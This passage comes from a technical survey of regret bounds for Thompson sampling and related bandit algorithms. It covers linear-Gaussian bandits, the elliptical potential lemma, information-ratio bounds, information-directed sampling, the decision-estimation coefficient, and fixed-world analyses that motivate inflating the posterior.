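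Bubeck and Liu also apply Thompson sampling to the case where the learner knows the best mean and the gap Δ, but not which of two actions is better. The learner starts with two possible worlds at even odds, and after t rounds the log-odds in favour of the true world are tΔ²/2 on average. With noise of variance 1, the regret is at most Δ + 578/Δ at every horizon. For Δ = 0.1 this bound is about 5,780, compared with about 160 for the simple threshold policy described earlier. But Thompson sampling did better than that policy in their small simulation, so the large constant probably comes from the proof rather than the algorithm.

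### Rewards that are linear in unknown coefficients

The bounds for K actions are useless when there are more actions than rounds. A learner can still do well if each reward also carries information about actions it has not tried. In the linear model, every action a is a list of d numbers, such as the amounts of d ingredients in a mixture. Its mean reward is

θ·a = θ_1 a_1 + θ_2 a_2 + … + θ_d a_d,

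where θ is a list of d unknown coefficients. The observed reward is θ·a plus normal noise with standard deviation σ. The length of an action, √(a_1² + … + a_d²), is at most r. The prior for θ is normal with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ₀. The diagonal of Σ₀ holds the prior variances of the coefficients, and its trace Tr(Σ₀) is their sum.

The posterior is then also normal. After t rounds its covariance matrix is

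Σ_t = (Σ₀⁻¹ + (A_1 A_1ᵀ + … + A_t A_tᵀ)/σ²)⁻¹,

where AAᵀ is the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the product of the i-th and j-th components of A. Thompson sampling draws coefficients θ̂ from the posterior and takes the action with the largest θ̂·a. If the possible actions are all the points that satisfy a set of linear constraints, this is an ordinary linear programme, which computers solve quickly. The usual UCB method has to maximise a curved function over the same set, and Russo and Van Roy point out that this problem is NP-hard. With their split and existing confidence bounds for linear rewards, they proved a Bayesian regret of order d√T · log T for Thompson sampling, however many actions there are.

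Zhu, Duchi and Van Roy use a shorter split in *Prior Diffusiveness and Regret in the Linear-Gaussian Bandit*. The highest mean reward in the true world is θ·A_best, and the highest in the drawn world is θ̂·A_t. They have the same distribution given the record, so

E[θ·A_best − θ·A_t] = E[(θ̂ − θ)·A_t].

The expected loss in a round is therefore the average amount by which the chosen action's mean reward in the drawn world θ̂ exceeds its true mean reward. Let s_t be the standard deviation of that action's mean reward under the posterior at the start of round t. Apart from rare events and logarithmic terms, the excess is at most about √(2d) · s_t. If the learner chose the action without looking at θ̂, the typical error would be about √2 · s_t. The bound is larger because the learner picks the action that looks best under θ̂, and in d dimensions this can be an action for which many small errors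 add up rather than cancel.

### Why the total uncertainty is limited

We still need to bound the sum of s_t over the T rounds. Suppose there is one coefficient, every action is 1, and the prior variance and the noise variance are both 1. The variance of the mean reward is then 1 before the first round, 1/2 before the second, 1/3 before the third, and so on. Over 10,000 rounds, these variances add up to only 9.8. With ten coefficients and a learner that measures each in turn, they add up to about 75.

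The elliptical potential lemma extends this to any sequence of actions, including actions the learner chooses in response to its data. The lemma is named after the region of plausible coefficients, which is an ellipsoid. Its proof tracks the determinant of the covariance matrix, which is proportional to the square of the ellipsoid's volume. *The Elliptical Potential Lemma Revisited* (Carpentier, Vernade and Abbasi-Yadkori, 2020) describes the lemma as a key part of the regret analysis of UCB methods for linear rewards.

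1. An action with standard deviation s_t divides the determinant by 1 + s_t²/σ².
2. Taking logarithms and adding up, Σ_t log(1 + s_t²/σ²) = log(det Σ₀ / det Σ_T).
3. The right-hand side is at most d · log(1 + r²λT/(dσ²)), where λ is the largest prior variance in any direction. It grows only logarithmically with T.
4. If s_t is never larger than σ, then s_t²/σ² is at most 2 log(1 + s_t²/σ²). The sum of s_t² is therefore at most 2dσ² times the logarithm in step 3.
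5. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of s_t is at most σ√(2dT) times the square root of that logarithm.

Multiplying by √(2d) gives a regret bound of order σd√T, up to logarithmic factors. One factor of √d comes from the number of directions the learner has to explore, and the other comes from choosing the action that looks best.

For bounded rewards, Dong and Van Roy (2018), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis for Thompson Sampling with Many Actions*, used an information-based proof to reduce the factor of log T in Russo and Van Roy's bound to √(log T). *Chained Information-Theoretic bounds and Tight Regret Rate for Linear Bandit Problems* removes the logarithm, giving a rate of d√T, for a variant that updates its record only every second round. It leaves open whether Thompson sampling itself also achieves this rate.

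In the high-dimensional Gaussian problem discussed earlier, *Exact Bayes Regret and Asymptotic Optimality in High-Dimensional Gaussian Bandits* shows that the total regret of Thompson sampling is always between one and two times the lowest possible. With noisy rewards, this ratio approaches two as the horizon grows relative to the dimension.

### The one-off cost of a spread-out prior

Step 4 of the lemma fails when the learner's uncertainty about a reward, s_t, is much larger than the noise level σ. If s_t is 100 times σ, then s_t²/σ² is 10,000, while 2 log(1 + s_t²/σ²) is about 18. Some versions of the lemma assume this doesn't happen. *Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models* (2025) proves a version that holds for any prior covariance but replaces s_t²/σ² with 1 whenever it exceeds 1. The regret in those rounds then needs a separate bound.

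Earlier regret bounds for Thompson sampling grew much worse as the prior widened. In 2020 Kalkanli and Özgür proved a bound of order d√(T(σ² + r²Tr(Σ₀))), up to a logarithmic factor. Here the spread of the prior multiplies √T, as if the learner's initial uncertainty raised its regret for the whole horizon.

But large uncertainty does not last. For example, if a single coefficient has a prior standard deviation of 100 and the noise level is 1, one observation reduces the standard deviation to about 1. Zhu and colleagues use this in a new version of the lemma, which treats two kinds of round separately.

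- When s_t² is at most 2σ², the usual argument with the determinant applies.
- When s_t² is larger than 2σ², they compare s_t with the fall in Tr(Σ_t^(1/2)), the sum of the posterior standard deviations along the ellipsoid's axes. They prove that s_t is at most 3r times this fall. The sum never rises and cannot go below zero, so all these rounds together contribute at most 3r · Tr(Σ₀^(1/2)).

In the example with one coefficient, the sum falls by 99 in the first round, and s_t = 100 is well below 3 × 99. Multiplying both contributions by the factor of order √d gives a Bayesian regret of order

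σd√T + d · r · √Tr(Σ₀),

up to logarithmic factors. The first term depends on the noise and grows with the horizon. Apart from logarithms, the second does not grow with T. Its size has a simple explanation. A learner that knows nothing about θ loses about r√Tr(Σ₀) per round, and it needs about d rounds to look in every direction once.

The table compares the two bounds for ten coefficients with equal prior standard deviations, 10,000 rounds and σ = r = 1. These bounds omit constants and logarithms, but the lower bounds, which hold for every learner, include their constants.

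| Prior standard deviation | Earlier bound | New bound | Lower bound, long-run | Lower bound, one-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,300 | 1,000 + 32 | 686 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 31,600 | 1,000 + 316 | 715 | 45 |
| 100 | 316,000 | 1,000 + 3,160 | 718 | 453 |

Making the prior 100 times as wide multiplies the earlier bound by almost 100 and the new one by about four. In the last row, the one-off term is still larger than the long-run term, and it stays larger until about 100,000 rounds. The true guarantee is much weaker than these figures, because the constants and logarithms in the theorem multiply the long-run term by roughly 20 or more. The comparison therefore indicates how regret depends on the prior but does not predict its size.

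### Why no learner can avoid the one-off cost

The lower bounds in the table assume that the learner can choose any action of length r. The best action then points in the same direction as θ, and the learner loses more as the angle between its action and θ grows. Under the prior, every direction of θ is equally likely, so any action in the first round loses, on average, r times the average length of θ, which is 308 in the last row of the table.

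Each later round improves the situation only a little, because a reward measures θ along a single direction.

1. After t rounds, the learner has measured θ along at most t directions. In the remaining directions it still has only its prior.
2. The learner's action can point along its best estimate, but it cannot follow the part of θ that lies in the unmeasured directions. The loss is roughly r times the squared length of that part, divided by twice the length of θ.
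3. The expected loss in the next round is therefore at least r/(π√Tr(Σ₀)) times the sum of all the prior variances except the t + 1 largest.

If every coefficient has prior standard deviation S, adding up these losses over at least d rounds gives a regret of at least rS√d · (d − 1)/(2π). Since √Tr(Σ₀) = S√d, this matches the d · r · √Tr(Σ₀) term in the upper bound up to a constant and logarithms. The lower bound does not depend on the noise level, so it holds even if the learner observes rewards without noise.

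The long-run lower bound comes from a trade-off in each of the d − 1 directions other than the learner's current estimate of the best one. If the learner rarely explores a direction, it stays uncertain about θ there and its actions remain slightly off. If it explores the direction often, it loses reward by doing so. These two losses are inversely related, so their sum is at least of order σ√T per direction. Zhu and colleagues obtain a lower bound of √(2/π) · (d − 1)σ√T, minus an amount that does not grow with T.

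For very uneven priors, the upper and lower bounds on the one-off part of the regret are far apart. If one coefficient has a prior standard deviation of 100 and the other nine have 1, the one-off lower bound is only 0.14, although the first round alone adds about 80 to the regret. The upper bound's second term is about 1,000 before constants, even though a few observations would be enough to estimate the only coefficient that matters much. The theorem itself contains the tighter quantity r√d · Tr(Σ₀^(1/2)), which is about 345 here.

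## How does information theory bound regret?

Information-theoretic proofs bound regret using the learner's uncertainty about which action is best, whereas confidence-bound proofs use its uncertainty about rewards. A learner loses reward when it takes inferior actions, but it usually learns something about the best action from what it observes, and there is only a limited amount to learn. In *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling*, Russo and Van Roy (2014) turned this idea into a short proof that also accounts for how much the learner knows at the start.

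### The information ratio

At the start of round t, let r_t be the regret the learner expects in that round, given its record so far. Let g_t be the mutual information between the identity of the best action and what the learner is about to observe, which is the expected drop in entropy about the best action. The information ratio is

Γ_t = r_t² / g_t.

If the ratio of squared regret to information gained is small, the learner loses a lot only in rounds where it also learns a lot. The ratio uses squared regret because a learner that loses about Δ typically gains information of order Δ², which makes the ratio comparable across large and small gaps.

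Consider two coins that land heads with probabilities 0.5 and 0.6, where each is equally likely to be the better one. Thompson sampling tosses each with probability 1/2, so its expected regret on the first toss is 0.05, and it gains an expected 0.00506 nats of information about which coin is better. The information ratio, which is the squared expected regret divided by the expected information gain, is therefore 0.0025/0.00506, or about 0.49. The ratio falls as the learner becomes more confident, to about 0.18 when one coin has a 90% chance of being the better one.

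### The general bound

Suppose the information ratio never exceeds Γ, and let H be the entropy of the best action under the prior. Then

BR_T ≤ √(Γ · H · T).

1. By the definition of the ratio, r_t = √(Γ_t · g_t), which is at most √(Γ · g_t).
2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of √g_t over T rounds is at most √T times the square root of the sum of g_t. Averaging over all possible records preserves this, because the average of square roots is at most the square root of the average. The regret is therefore at most √(Γ · T · G), where G is the total information the learner expects to gain.
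3. Information gains add up over rounds, so G equals H minus the entropy that remains after T rounds. Entropy cannot be negative, so G is at most H.

The proof does not depend on how the learner chooses its actions, so the bound applies to any policy whose information ratio stays below Γ.

For the two coins, Γ is about 0.5 and H is 0.693, so the bound is 59 at T = 10,000. By a normal approximation, Thompson sampling's actual Bayesian regret is only about 7, whatever the horizon. The bound grows like √T because it applies the largest information ratio to every round, although the ratio shrinks as the learner finds out which coin is better.

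### Why the ratio is at most K/2

For Thompson sampling with K actions and rewards between 0 and 1, the information ratio is at most K/2 under any prior and after any history of actions and rewards. Let p(a) be the posterior probability that action a is best, m(a) its posterior mean reward, and m(a|b) its posterior mean reward given that action b is best.

1. The best action is a with probability p(a), and its mean reward is then m(a|a). Thompson sampling also takes a with probability p(a), but its choice is independent of the true world given the record, so it expects only m(a). The expected regret is therefore

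   r = Σ_a p(a) · [m(a|a) − m(a)].

2. Mutual information is an average of KL divergences. Let D(a|b) be the divergence from a's current reward distribution to the one the learner would expect if b were best. Then

   g = Σ_a Σ_b p(a) · p(b) · D(a|b).

3. By Pinsker's inequality, two reward distributions with divergence D have means at most √(D/2) apart. So D(a|b) is at least 2 · [m(a|b) − m(a)]², and

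   g ≥ 2 · Σ_a Σ_b p(a) · p(b) · [m(a|b) − m(a)]².

4. The sum in step 1 has K terms, so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

   r² ≤ K · Σ_a p(a)² · [m(a|a) − m(a)]².

5. The terms in step 4 are the terms of the double sum in step 3 with b = a. The other terms of the double sum are never negative, so including them can only increase the total. Hence r² ≤ K · g/2, and the ratio is at most K/2.

Step 5 drops the terms in which b differs from a. These terms measure how much the reward of one action reveals about whether another is best, so the bound is loose when the actions are related.

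For example, the ratio r²/g is at most d/2 when rewards are linear in d unknown coefficients. The proof uses the K × K matrix with entries √(p(a) · p(b)) · [m(a|b) − m(a)]. The regret r is the sum of the matrix's diagonal, and g is at least twice the sum of its squared entries. For any matrix of rank R, the square of the diagonal sum is at most R times the sum of the squared entries, so the ratio is at most R/2. With linear rewards, m(a|b) − m(a) is the dot product of a with the change in the d expected coefficients on learning that b is best. The matrix is therefore the product of a K × d matrix and a d × K matrix, so its rank is at most d.

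If the learner observes every action's reward in each round, its information gain does not depend on which action it chooses. Let D(a) be the divergence of the joint distribution of all the rewards, given that a is best, from their current joint distribution. By Pinsker's inequality, r is at most Σ_a p(a) · √(D(a)/2), which is at most √(g/2). The ratio r²/g is therefore at most 1/2, whatever the number of actions.

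In some problems, the learner sees more than its reward but not the outcome of every option. Suppose it funds m of d projects in each round and sees the outcome of each project it funds. Its reward is the average of those outcomes. If the outcomes are independent under the posterior, the information ratio is at most d/(2m²). For 5 of 20 projects, this bound is 0.4, compared with 10 if the learner saw only the average.

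### The bound in numbers

The table gives the regret bound for ten actions and T = 10,000. If all ten actions are equally likely to be best, H = log 10 = 2.303 nats. If one action has a 90% chance of being best and the other nine are equally likely, H = 0.545 nats.

| What the learner observes | Bound on Γ | Regret bound, equal chances | Regret bound, one action 90% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own reward, unrelated actions | 5 | 339 | 165 |
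| Its own reward, linear in 3 coefficients | 1.5 | 186 | 90 |
| All ten rewards | 0.5 | 107 | 52 |

With Γ = 5, a learner that loses 0.1 in a round must gain at least 0.1²/5 = 0.002 nats of information. It starts with 2.303 nats of uncertainty, so the expected number of rounds in which it loses this much is at most about 1,150.

The bound of 339 is far below the 4,430 that the best confidence-bound proof gives for the same problem, and also below the later bound of √(2KT), which is 447 here. When 55 or more actions are equally likely to be optimal, √(2KT) is the smaller bound, because √(ΓHT) then contains a factor of √(log K).

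Unlike √(2KT), the entropy bound falls when the prior favours some actions, and it tends to zero as the learner becomes certain which action is best. Russo and Van Roy believed theirs were the first regret bounds for any algorithm to depend on the learner's uncertainty about this.

### When there are too many actions for entropy

Entropy counts two actions as separate possibilities even if they are almost equally good. Suppose each action is a direction in the plane, and its mean reward is half the cosine of its angle to an unknown direction. With a million evenly spaced directions, each equally likely to be optimal, H is 13.8 nats. Since d = 2, Γ is at most 1, and the regret bound is 372 at T = 10,000. The bound grows without limit as the number of directions rises, although the problem barely changes.

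A learner doesn't need to know the exact direction. If it knows which of 100 equal arcs contains the best one, any direction in that arc costs it at most 0.001 per round. Finding the arc takes only log 100 = 4.6 nats. Dong and Van Roy used this idea, which comes from rate-distortion theory, the study of how much information an approximate description needs. They divide the possible worlds into groups, such that a learner who acts on one world in a group loses at most ε per round if another world in the group is the real one. Their bound is

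BR_T ≤ √(Γ · I · T) + εT,

where I is the information that the group's label carries about the world, which is at most the logarithm of the number of groups. For the 100 arcs this gives 215 + 10 = 225, whether there are a million directions or a billion.

The proof compares Thompson sampling with an imaginary learner.

1. In each round, the imaginary learner draws a group with its posterior probability and acts on a representative world from that group.
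2. Dong and Van Roy show that there are representatives for which Thompson sampling's expected regret is at most ε higher than the imaginary learner's, while the imaginary learner gains no more information about the true group than Thompson sampling does.
3. The general bound then applies to the imaginary learner, with the group in place of the best action. Thompson sampling adds at most ε per round.

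For linear rewards, the imaginary learner's ratio is also at most d/2. If actions and coefficients have length at most 1, the regret bound is d · √(T · log(3 + 3√(2T)/d)), or about 1,950 for d = 10 dimensions and T = 10,000 rounds. The bound does not depend on the number of actions.

The original proof needs a finite set of worlds. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling with Infinite Action Spaces* (Gouverneur, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues, 2025) removes this restriction with a lemma about averages. For any two non-negative quantities that vary over a set, some weighted mixture of two points has an average of each quantity no higher than that quantity's average over the whole set. Here the quantities are a reward and an information gain, so two representatives per group are enough even when the worlds form a continuum. The linear bound falls slightly, to about 1,930 in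 the same example.

### The logistic case

Many rewards are yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a user clicks on an advertisement. In the logistic model, the chance of a reward is exp(βx)/(1 + exp(βx)), where x = θ·a, and the parameter θ and action a are vectors of length at most 1. The slope β sets how sharply the chance rises with x. Almost all earlier regret bounds contained a factor of e^β, even though a steeper slope makes good actions easier to tell from bad ones.

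Dong and Van Roy had a bound without this factor, but it relied on a conjecture that they supported only by computation. In 2019, Dong and colleagues bounded Thompson sampling's own information ratio for β below 2 and used the result in the rate-distortion bound. Gouverneur, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues pointed out in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling for Logistic Bandits* (2024) that this step is wrong, because the rate-distortion bound requires the imaginary learner's ratio.

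Their own proof uses the ordinary ratio. It rounds the unknown coefficients to a grid with spacing ε, which changes the information gained per round by at most βε. The regret is then at most √(Γ · T · (H_ε + εβT)), where H_ε is the entropy of the rounded coefficients.

The published version, *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling for Logistic Bandit Problems* (Gouverneur, Oechtering and Skoglund, 2026), bounds the ratio by 16d/s², where s is the smallest value, over all possible θ, of θ·a for the best action. s equals 1 if θ always has length 1 and every possible θ is also available as an action. The regret bound is then of order d√(T log(βT/d)). In two dimensions and 10,000 rounds, raising β from 10 to 20 multiplies e^β by about 22,000 but increases this bound by only 3%.

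### Choosing actions to minimise the ratio

Thompson sampling never takes an action known to be suboptimal, even if that action would be very informative. Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling*, illustrate this with actions numbered 1 to K, one of which always yields a reward of 1 while the others yield 0. Another action, numbered 0, yields 1/(2j) if the good action is number j. Trying action 0 once therefore identifies the good action, but Thompson sampling never tries it because it is never the best action.

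Thompson sampling tries the ordinary actions one by one until it finds the good one. With K = 100, it loses 49.5 on average. UCB methods also never take action 0, because its highest plausible reward is always below 1. A learner that takes action 0 first loses less than 1 in total. In the first round, action 0 has a higher expected reward than any ordinary action, 0.026 against 0.01.

Information-directed sampling takes action 0 here. In each round it chooses the probabilities π(a) that minimise the information ratio,

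(Σ_a π(a) · Δ_t(a))² / Σ_a π(a) · g_t(a),

where Δ_t(a) is the expected regret of action a under the posterior and g_t(a) is the information it would give about the best action. With K = 100, the ratio is 0.21 for action 0 and 17.5 for an ordinary action. Thompson sampling's probabilities are one of the options, so information-directed sampling always has at most the ratio that Thompson sampling would have with the same posterior. All the upper bounds on Γ above therefore apply to it too. This does not prove that its regret is lower in every problem, because the two learners soon have different records.

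The probabilities are fairly easy to compute because the best mixture never needs more than two actions. Each action can be plotted as a point, with its expected regret on one axis and its information on the other, and mixtures of actions fill the polygon around these points. The mixture with the smallest ratio is either a corner of the polygon or a point on an edge between two corners. *Information-Directed Sampling for Causal Bandits* (2026) uses this to search over pairs of actions. Computing g_t(a) can still take a lot of work, especially when there are many actions.

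Randomising between two actions can be essential. Suppose action 1 succeeds with known probability 1/2, and action 2 succeeds with probability 3/4 or 1/4, with a 10% chance that it is 3/4. A learner that settles on action 1 gets no information about action 2, so it never switches, and its expected regret over 10,000 rounds is 250. The knowledge-gradient method values an observation by how much it improves the next decision. It gets stuck on action 1 because one success of action 2 would not be enough to make action 2 look better.

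In this example, information-directed sampling takes action 2 with probability 0.125 and Thompson sampling takes it with probability 0.1. Their information ratios are nearly the same, 0.412 and 0.417. Information-directed sampling can't keep choosing only action 1 while that action might be suboptimal, because the ratio is treated as infinite when expected regret is positive and information gain is zero. *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Multi-Objective Bandits* (2026) states this convention.

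The advantage of information-directed sampling over Thompson sampling can be much larger when one observation tests many possibilities at once. Suppose exactly one of 1,024 components is active, and each action puts equal weight on a chosen set of components. The reward is 1 divided by the size of the set if the set contains the active component, and 0 otherwise. Thompson sampling tests one component at a time, so its initial information ratio is 129 and its average regret is about 512. Information-directed sampling tests half of the remaining components in each round, so its initial information ratio is 1.44. It finds the active component in ten rounds, with a regret of about 9.

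The information must concern the best action, not the world as a whole. Russo and Van Roy describe a shop that can display any set of products to a customer, who picks a favourite. Displaying everything is always best, so there is nothing to learn about the best action. A learner that also values information about the customer's full ranking may keep removing favourites to see what the customer picks next. Bounds for Bayesian optimisation nevertheless use the maximum information gain, which measures information about the whole unknown function.

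In Russo and Van Roy's simulations with coins, normal rewards and linear rewards, information-directed sampling had lower regret than UCB methods and Thompson sampling. *Information-directed sampling for bandits* (2025) extends the general bound to discounted rewards. With discount factor α, the bound √(Γ · H · T) has 1/(1−α), the average length of the equivalent game, in place of the horizon T.

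### The decision-estimation coefficient

A low information ratio guarantees low regret, but a high ratio does not prove that regret must be high. Foster, Kakade and colleagues (2021), in *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making*, introduced a quantity that gives bounds in both directions. It applies to any problem in which the learner knows a class of models that contains the true one. Let M₀ be a reference model, such as the learner's current estimate, and let λ be the price of a unit of information. The decision-estimation coefficient is

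dec(λ) = max over M₀ of min over π of max over M of { E[regret in M] − λ · E[h²(M, M₀)] }.

The learner chooses action probabilities π, and then an opponent chooses the true model M. The squared Hellinger distance h² measures how much the distribution of observations from an action differs between M and the reference model M₀. For distributions P and Q, h²(P, Q) = Σ_x (√P(x) − √Q(x))². If the decision-estimation coefficient is small, the learner can choose π so that any model under which it would incur large regret also produces data clearly different from those of M₀.

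This leads directly to a method, which Foster and colleagues call Estimation-to-Decisions.

1. Estimate the model from the data so far and use the estimate as M₀.
2. Find the probabilities π that solve the minimisation for this M₀.
3. Draw an action from π, record the observation, and return to step 1.

The expected regret in each round is at most dec(λ) plus λ times the squared estimation error, by the definition of the coefficient. For a class of N models, a standard estimator keeps the total squared error at about log N, so the total regret over T rounds is at most about T · dec(λ) + λ · log N.

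For the lower bound, Foster and colleagues show that every learner has a regret of order

max over λ of min( T · dec(λ), λ )

in some model of the class, up to logarithmic factors. Here dec is a version of the coefficient that allows only alternatives M whose best reward is not much higher than that of M₀. This generalises the two-world argument, with M₀ and M as the two worlds. With K unrelated actions, the coefficient is of order K/λ. The two terms are then equal at λ of order √(KT), which gives the familiar √(KT) bound. The result is useful for rates but not for actual figures, because the version that holds with a stated probability includes a division by at least 196,608.

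The information ratio and the coefficient are closely related. Since r = √(Γ · g), and √(xy) is at most x/(4λ) + λy for positive x and y,

r − λ · g ≤ Γ/(4λ).

So if some policy keeps the ratio below Γ under every prior, the coefficient is at most Γ/(4λ). This bound applies to the version of the coefficient that uses KL divergence and has the opponent commit to a prior first. Under mild conditions, the order in which the two players commit does not change the coefficient, as with the minimax theorem for regret.

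The converse fails, as Foster and colleagues show for rewards that vary over a d-dimensional cube with slope at most 1. For a simplified calculation, suppose the mean reward is flat except for one bump of height h. The slope limit makes the bump about h wide, so it could be in about h^(−d) places. A learner that doesn't know where it is loses about h per round. Each round, the learner hits the bump with probability about h^d and then gains about h² nats, so its expected information gain is about h^(d+2). The ratio of squared regret to information is therefore about h²/h^(d+2) = h^(−d), which grows without limit as h shrinks.

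The coefficient remains finite because it subtracts the information instead of dividing by it. The difference h − λ · h^(d+2) is largest when h is of order λ^(−1/(d+1)), so the coefficient is also of that order. Setting T · λ^(−1/(d+1)) equal to λ gives a regret of order T^((d+1)/(d+2)), which is the optimal rate up to logarithmic factors. In one dimension this is T^(2/3). Later versions of the information ratio with an adjustable parameter also avoid the division problem, and Foster and colleagues showed in follow-up work that one of them coincides with the coefficient for the class enlarged by all mixtures of its models.

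### What the coefficient leaves open

The upper and lower bounds still differ by the error in estimating the model, which can be large. With ten coins whose probabilities may each take one of 100 values, log N is 46. Foster and colleagues also prove a bound that replaces log N with the logarithm of the number of actions, which is 2.3 in this example. Their proof uses the minimax theorem, so it does not construct the learner, but later work supplied an algorithm.

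The upper bound is loose in some problems and the lower bound in others. For K unrelated actions, the lower bound of √(KT) has the right rate, and the upper bound is too high by a factor of √(log K). For linear rewards on a d-dimensional ball, the upper bound of about d√T has the right rate, and the lower bound of √(dT) is too low by a factor of √d, which is 10 in 100 dimensions.

In 2023, Foster and colleagues replaced the penalty λ · h² with a hard limit on the distance between M and M₀. This removed the other main gaps, including the one that arose because the two bounds considered different alternative models. According to *An Improved Model-Free Decision-Estimation Coefficient with Applications in Adversarial MDPs* (2025), the remaining gap of log N and the trade-off behind it are "largely unsolved".

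Other recent work bounds the loss in a learner's worst runs, say the worst 1%, instead of the average loss. *Risk level dependent Minimax Quantile lower bounds for Interactive Statistical Decision Making* (2025) derives lower bounds that depend on this percentage, the risk level. *Minimax Quantile Lower Bounds for Interactive Statistical Decision Making with Privacy* (2026) obtains such bounds without the coefficient, using interactive versions of Fano's and Le Cam's classical statistical methods for proving lower bounds.

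## How does Thompson sampling fare in one fixed world and in its worst runs?

A low Bayesian regret guarantees little about regret in worlds with low prior probability. With two coins and independent uniform priors, the √(2KT) bound limits the Bayesian regret of Thompson sampling to 200 at T = 10,000. The worlds in which the first coin's probability lies within 0.01 of 0.5 and the second's within 0.01 of 0.6 have total prior probability 0.0004. The bound therefore limits average regret in these worlds only to 500,000, although always choosing the worse coin would give a regret of about 1,000.

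The Bayesian proofs also don't apply in a fixed world. They require the sampled action and the best action to have the same distribution given the record, but in a fixed world the best action isn't random. The prior then only helps the algorithm generate random draws, and researchers need other proofs to bound the regret in every world.

### Independent actions

The first logarithmic bound on the fixed-world regret of Thompson sampling came with Agrawal and Goyal (2011), in *Analysis of Thompson Sampling for the multi-armed bandit problem*. For two actions it is of order (log T)/Δ + 1/Δ³. A year later, Kaufmann, Korda and Munos (2012), in *Thompson Sampling*, proved for coins with uniform priors that, for every ε > 0,

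R_T ≤ (1 + ε) · Σ_a Δ(a) · (log T + log log T) / D(P_a, P_best) + C,

where C depends on ε and on the coins but not on T. Thompson sampling therefore attains the exact Lai–Robbins constant. Agrawal and Goyal (2012), in *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling*, gave another proof of this and added a worst-case bound of order √(KT log T). This exceeds the minimax rate only by a factor of √(log T).

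The usual proof for UCB methods does not carry over to Thompson sampling because it needs the best action's upper bound to stay above its true mean nearly always, whereas a posterior draw for the best action falls below the true mean about half the time, however much data there is. Agrawal and Goyal instead count how often the best action's draw is unluckily low. For coins A and B with means 0.5 and 0.6, we can choose two thresholds in between, say x = 0.52 and y = 0.55, and divide the tosses of A into three groups.

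1. A's average is above x. This becomes exponentially rare as the learner tosses A, so the expected number of such tosses stays bounded as T grows.
2. A's average is at most x, but its draw is above y. After (log T)/D(x, y) tosses of A, the chance of this is at most 1/T per round. The group therefore has at most (log T)/D(x, y) + 1 tosses on average.
3. A's average is at most x and its draw is at most y. The learner then tosses A only if B's draw is also at most y.

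For the third group, let p be the probability that B's draw exceeds y, given the record. Agrawal and Goyal show that tosses of A in this group are at most (1 − p)/p times as likely as tosses of B. Since p changes only when the learner tosses B, the learner makes at most (1 − p)/p of these tosses of A on average between one toss of B and the next. If B has paid 6 times in 10 tosses, p is 0.60 and the limit is 0.7 tosses of A. If B has paid only twice in 10 tosses, which has a probability of about 1%, p is 0.015 and the limit is 67. Averaged over B's possible records, the limit falls towards zero so quickly as tosses of B accumulate that its sum over all of them stays bounded as T grows.

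Only the second group grows with T. As x falls towards 0.5 and y rises towards 0.6, its size approaches (log T)/D(0.5, 0.6), the number in the Lai–Robbins theorem. For the worst-case bound, Agrawal and Goyal place the thresholds at one third and two thirds of the gap Δ, which gives regret of order (log T)/Δ for each inferior action. Actions with gaps below √(K log T / T) add at most √(KT log T) regret in total, and the K or fewer actions with larger gaps add regret of at most the same order.

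Kaufmann and colleagues instead show that the learner rarely neglects the best action. If it has taken that action only a few times by round t, it must have gone a long stretch taking only inferior ones. During the first half of the stretch it learns a lot about them, so their draws settle near their true means. The best action's draw would then have to fall below an inferior action's draw in every round of the second half, which is very unlikely. In their simulations, Thompson sampling had lower regret than KL-UCB and two other methods that attain the Lai–Robbins constant.

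In 2017 Agrawal and Goyal reduced the remaining factor by proving that Thompson sampling with normal priors has a worst-case regret of exactly order √(KT log K). In 2020 Jin and colleagues removed the √(log K) factor with a variant that clips high draws, which has a worst-case regret of order √(KT).

### Why proofs inflate the posterior for linear rewards

When rewards are linear in d unknown coefficients, UCB methods have regret of order d√T in a fixed world, up to logarithms, which is the minimax rate. The general bound for Thompson sampling, from Agrawal and Goyal (2013) and Abeille and Lazaric (2017), is d^(3/2)√T, and it applies only to a modified algorithm that multiplies the posterior's standard deviation by a factor of order √d before sampling.

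A theorem by Hamidi and Bayati (2020), in *On Worst-case Regret of Linear Thompson Sampling*, shows where the extra √d comes from. Let ι be the inflation factor, and let ρ be the largest error to expect in the estimated reward of any action, in posterior standard deviations. For a guarantee that holds in every world, ρ has to be of order √d. Suppose that in each round the best reward in the drawn world is at least the best reward in the true world with probability p or more. The regret is then of order

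ρ · ι · √(dT/p),

up to logarithms. In the worst case, the learner underestimates the best action by ρ standard deviations. A draw makes up for this with probability Φ(−ρ/ι), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

For d = 25 and ρ = 5, p is about 1 in 3.5 million without inflation (ι = 1), and the factor ι/√p in the bound is about 1,900. With ι = 5, p is 0.16 and ι/√p is 13. The bound in *A General Theory of the Stochastic Linear Bandit and Its Applications* (2020) also divides by Φ(−ρ/ι), which makes it grow exponentially with d when there is no inflation. Setting ι = ρ, which is of order √d, removes the exponential and leaves d^(3/2)√T.

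### Two examples in which the uninflated method fails

Hamidi and Bayati also constructed problems in which the uninflated method has linear regret for a number of rounds exponential in d. In one, the learner's prior is that 3d coefficients are independent and normal with mean 0 and variance 1, but their true mean is μ > 0. The learner chooses among three actions in every round.

- Action 0 has a mean reward of zero whatever the coefficients are.
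- Action A′ has a mean reward of minus the sum of the first d coefficients, divided by √d.
- Action A has the mean reward of A′ plus the sum of the other 2d coefficients, divided by √d.

For d = 400 and μ = 1, the mean rewards of actions 0, A′ and A are about 0, −20 and +20. The learner takes A′ in the first round with probability 1/4 and observes a reward of about −20. Its prior counts as much as one observation, so it estimates the reward of A′ at −10. Because A contains the same first part and the learner knows nothing about the rest, its estimate for A is also −10, with a posterior standard deviation of 1.58. The draw for A exceeds zero about once in eight billion rounds, and the draw for A′ even less often. The learner therefore keeps taking action 0, which gives it no new information, and loses about 20 per round compared with taking A.

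Inflating the standard deviation solves the problem immediately. If the learner multiplies it by √1,200, or about 35, its draw for A exceeds zero 43% of the time.

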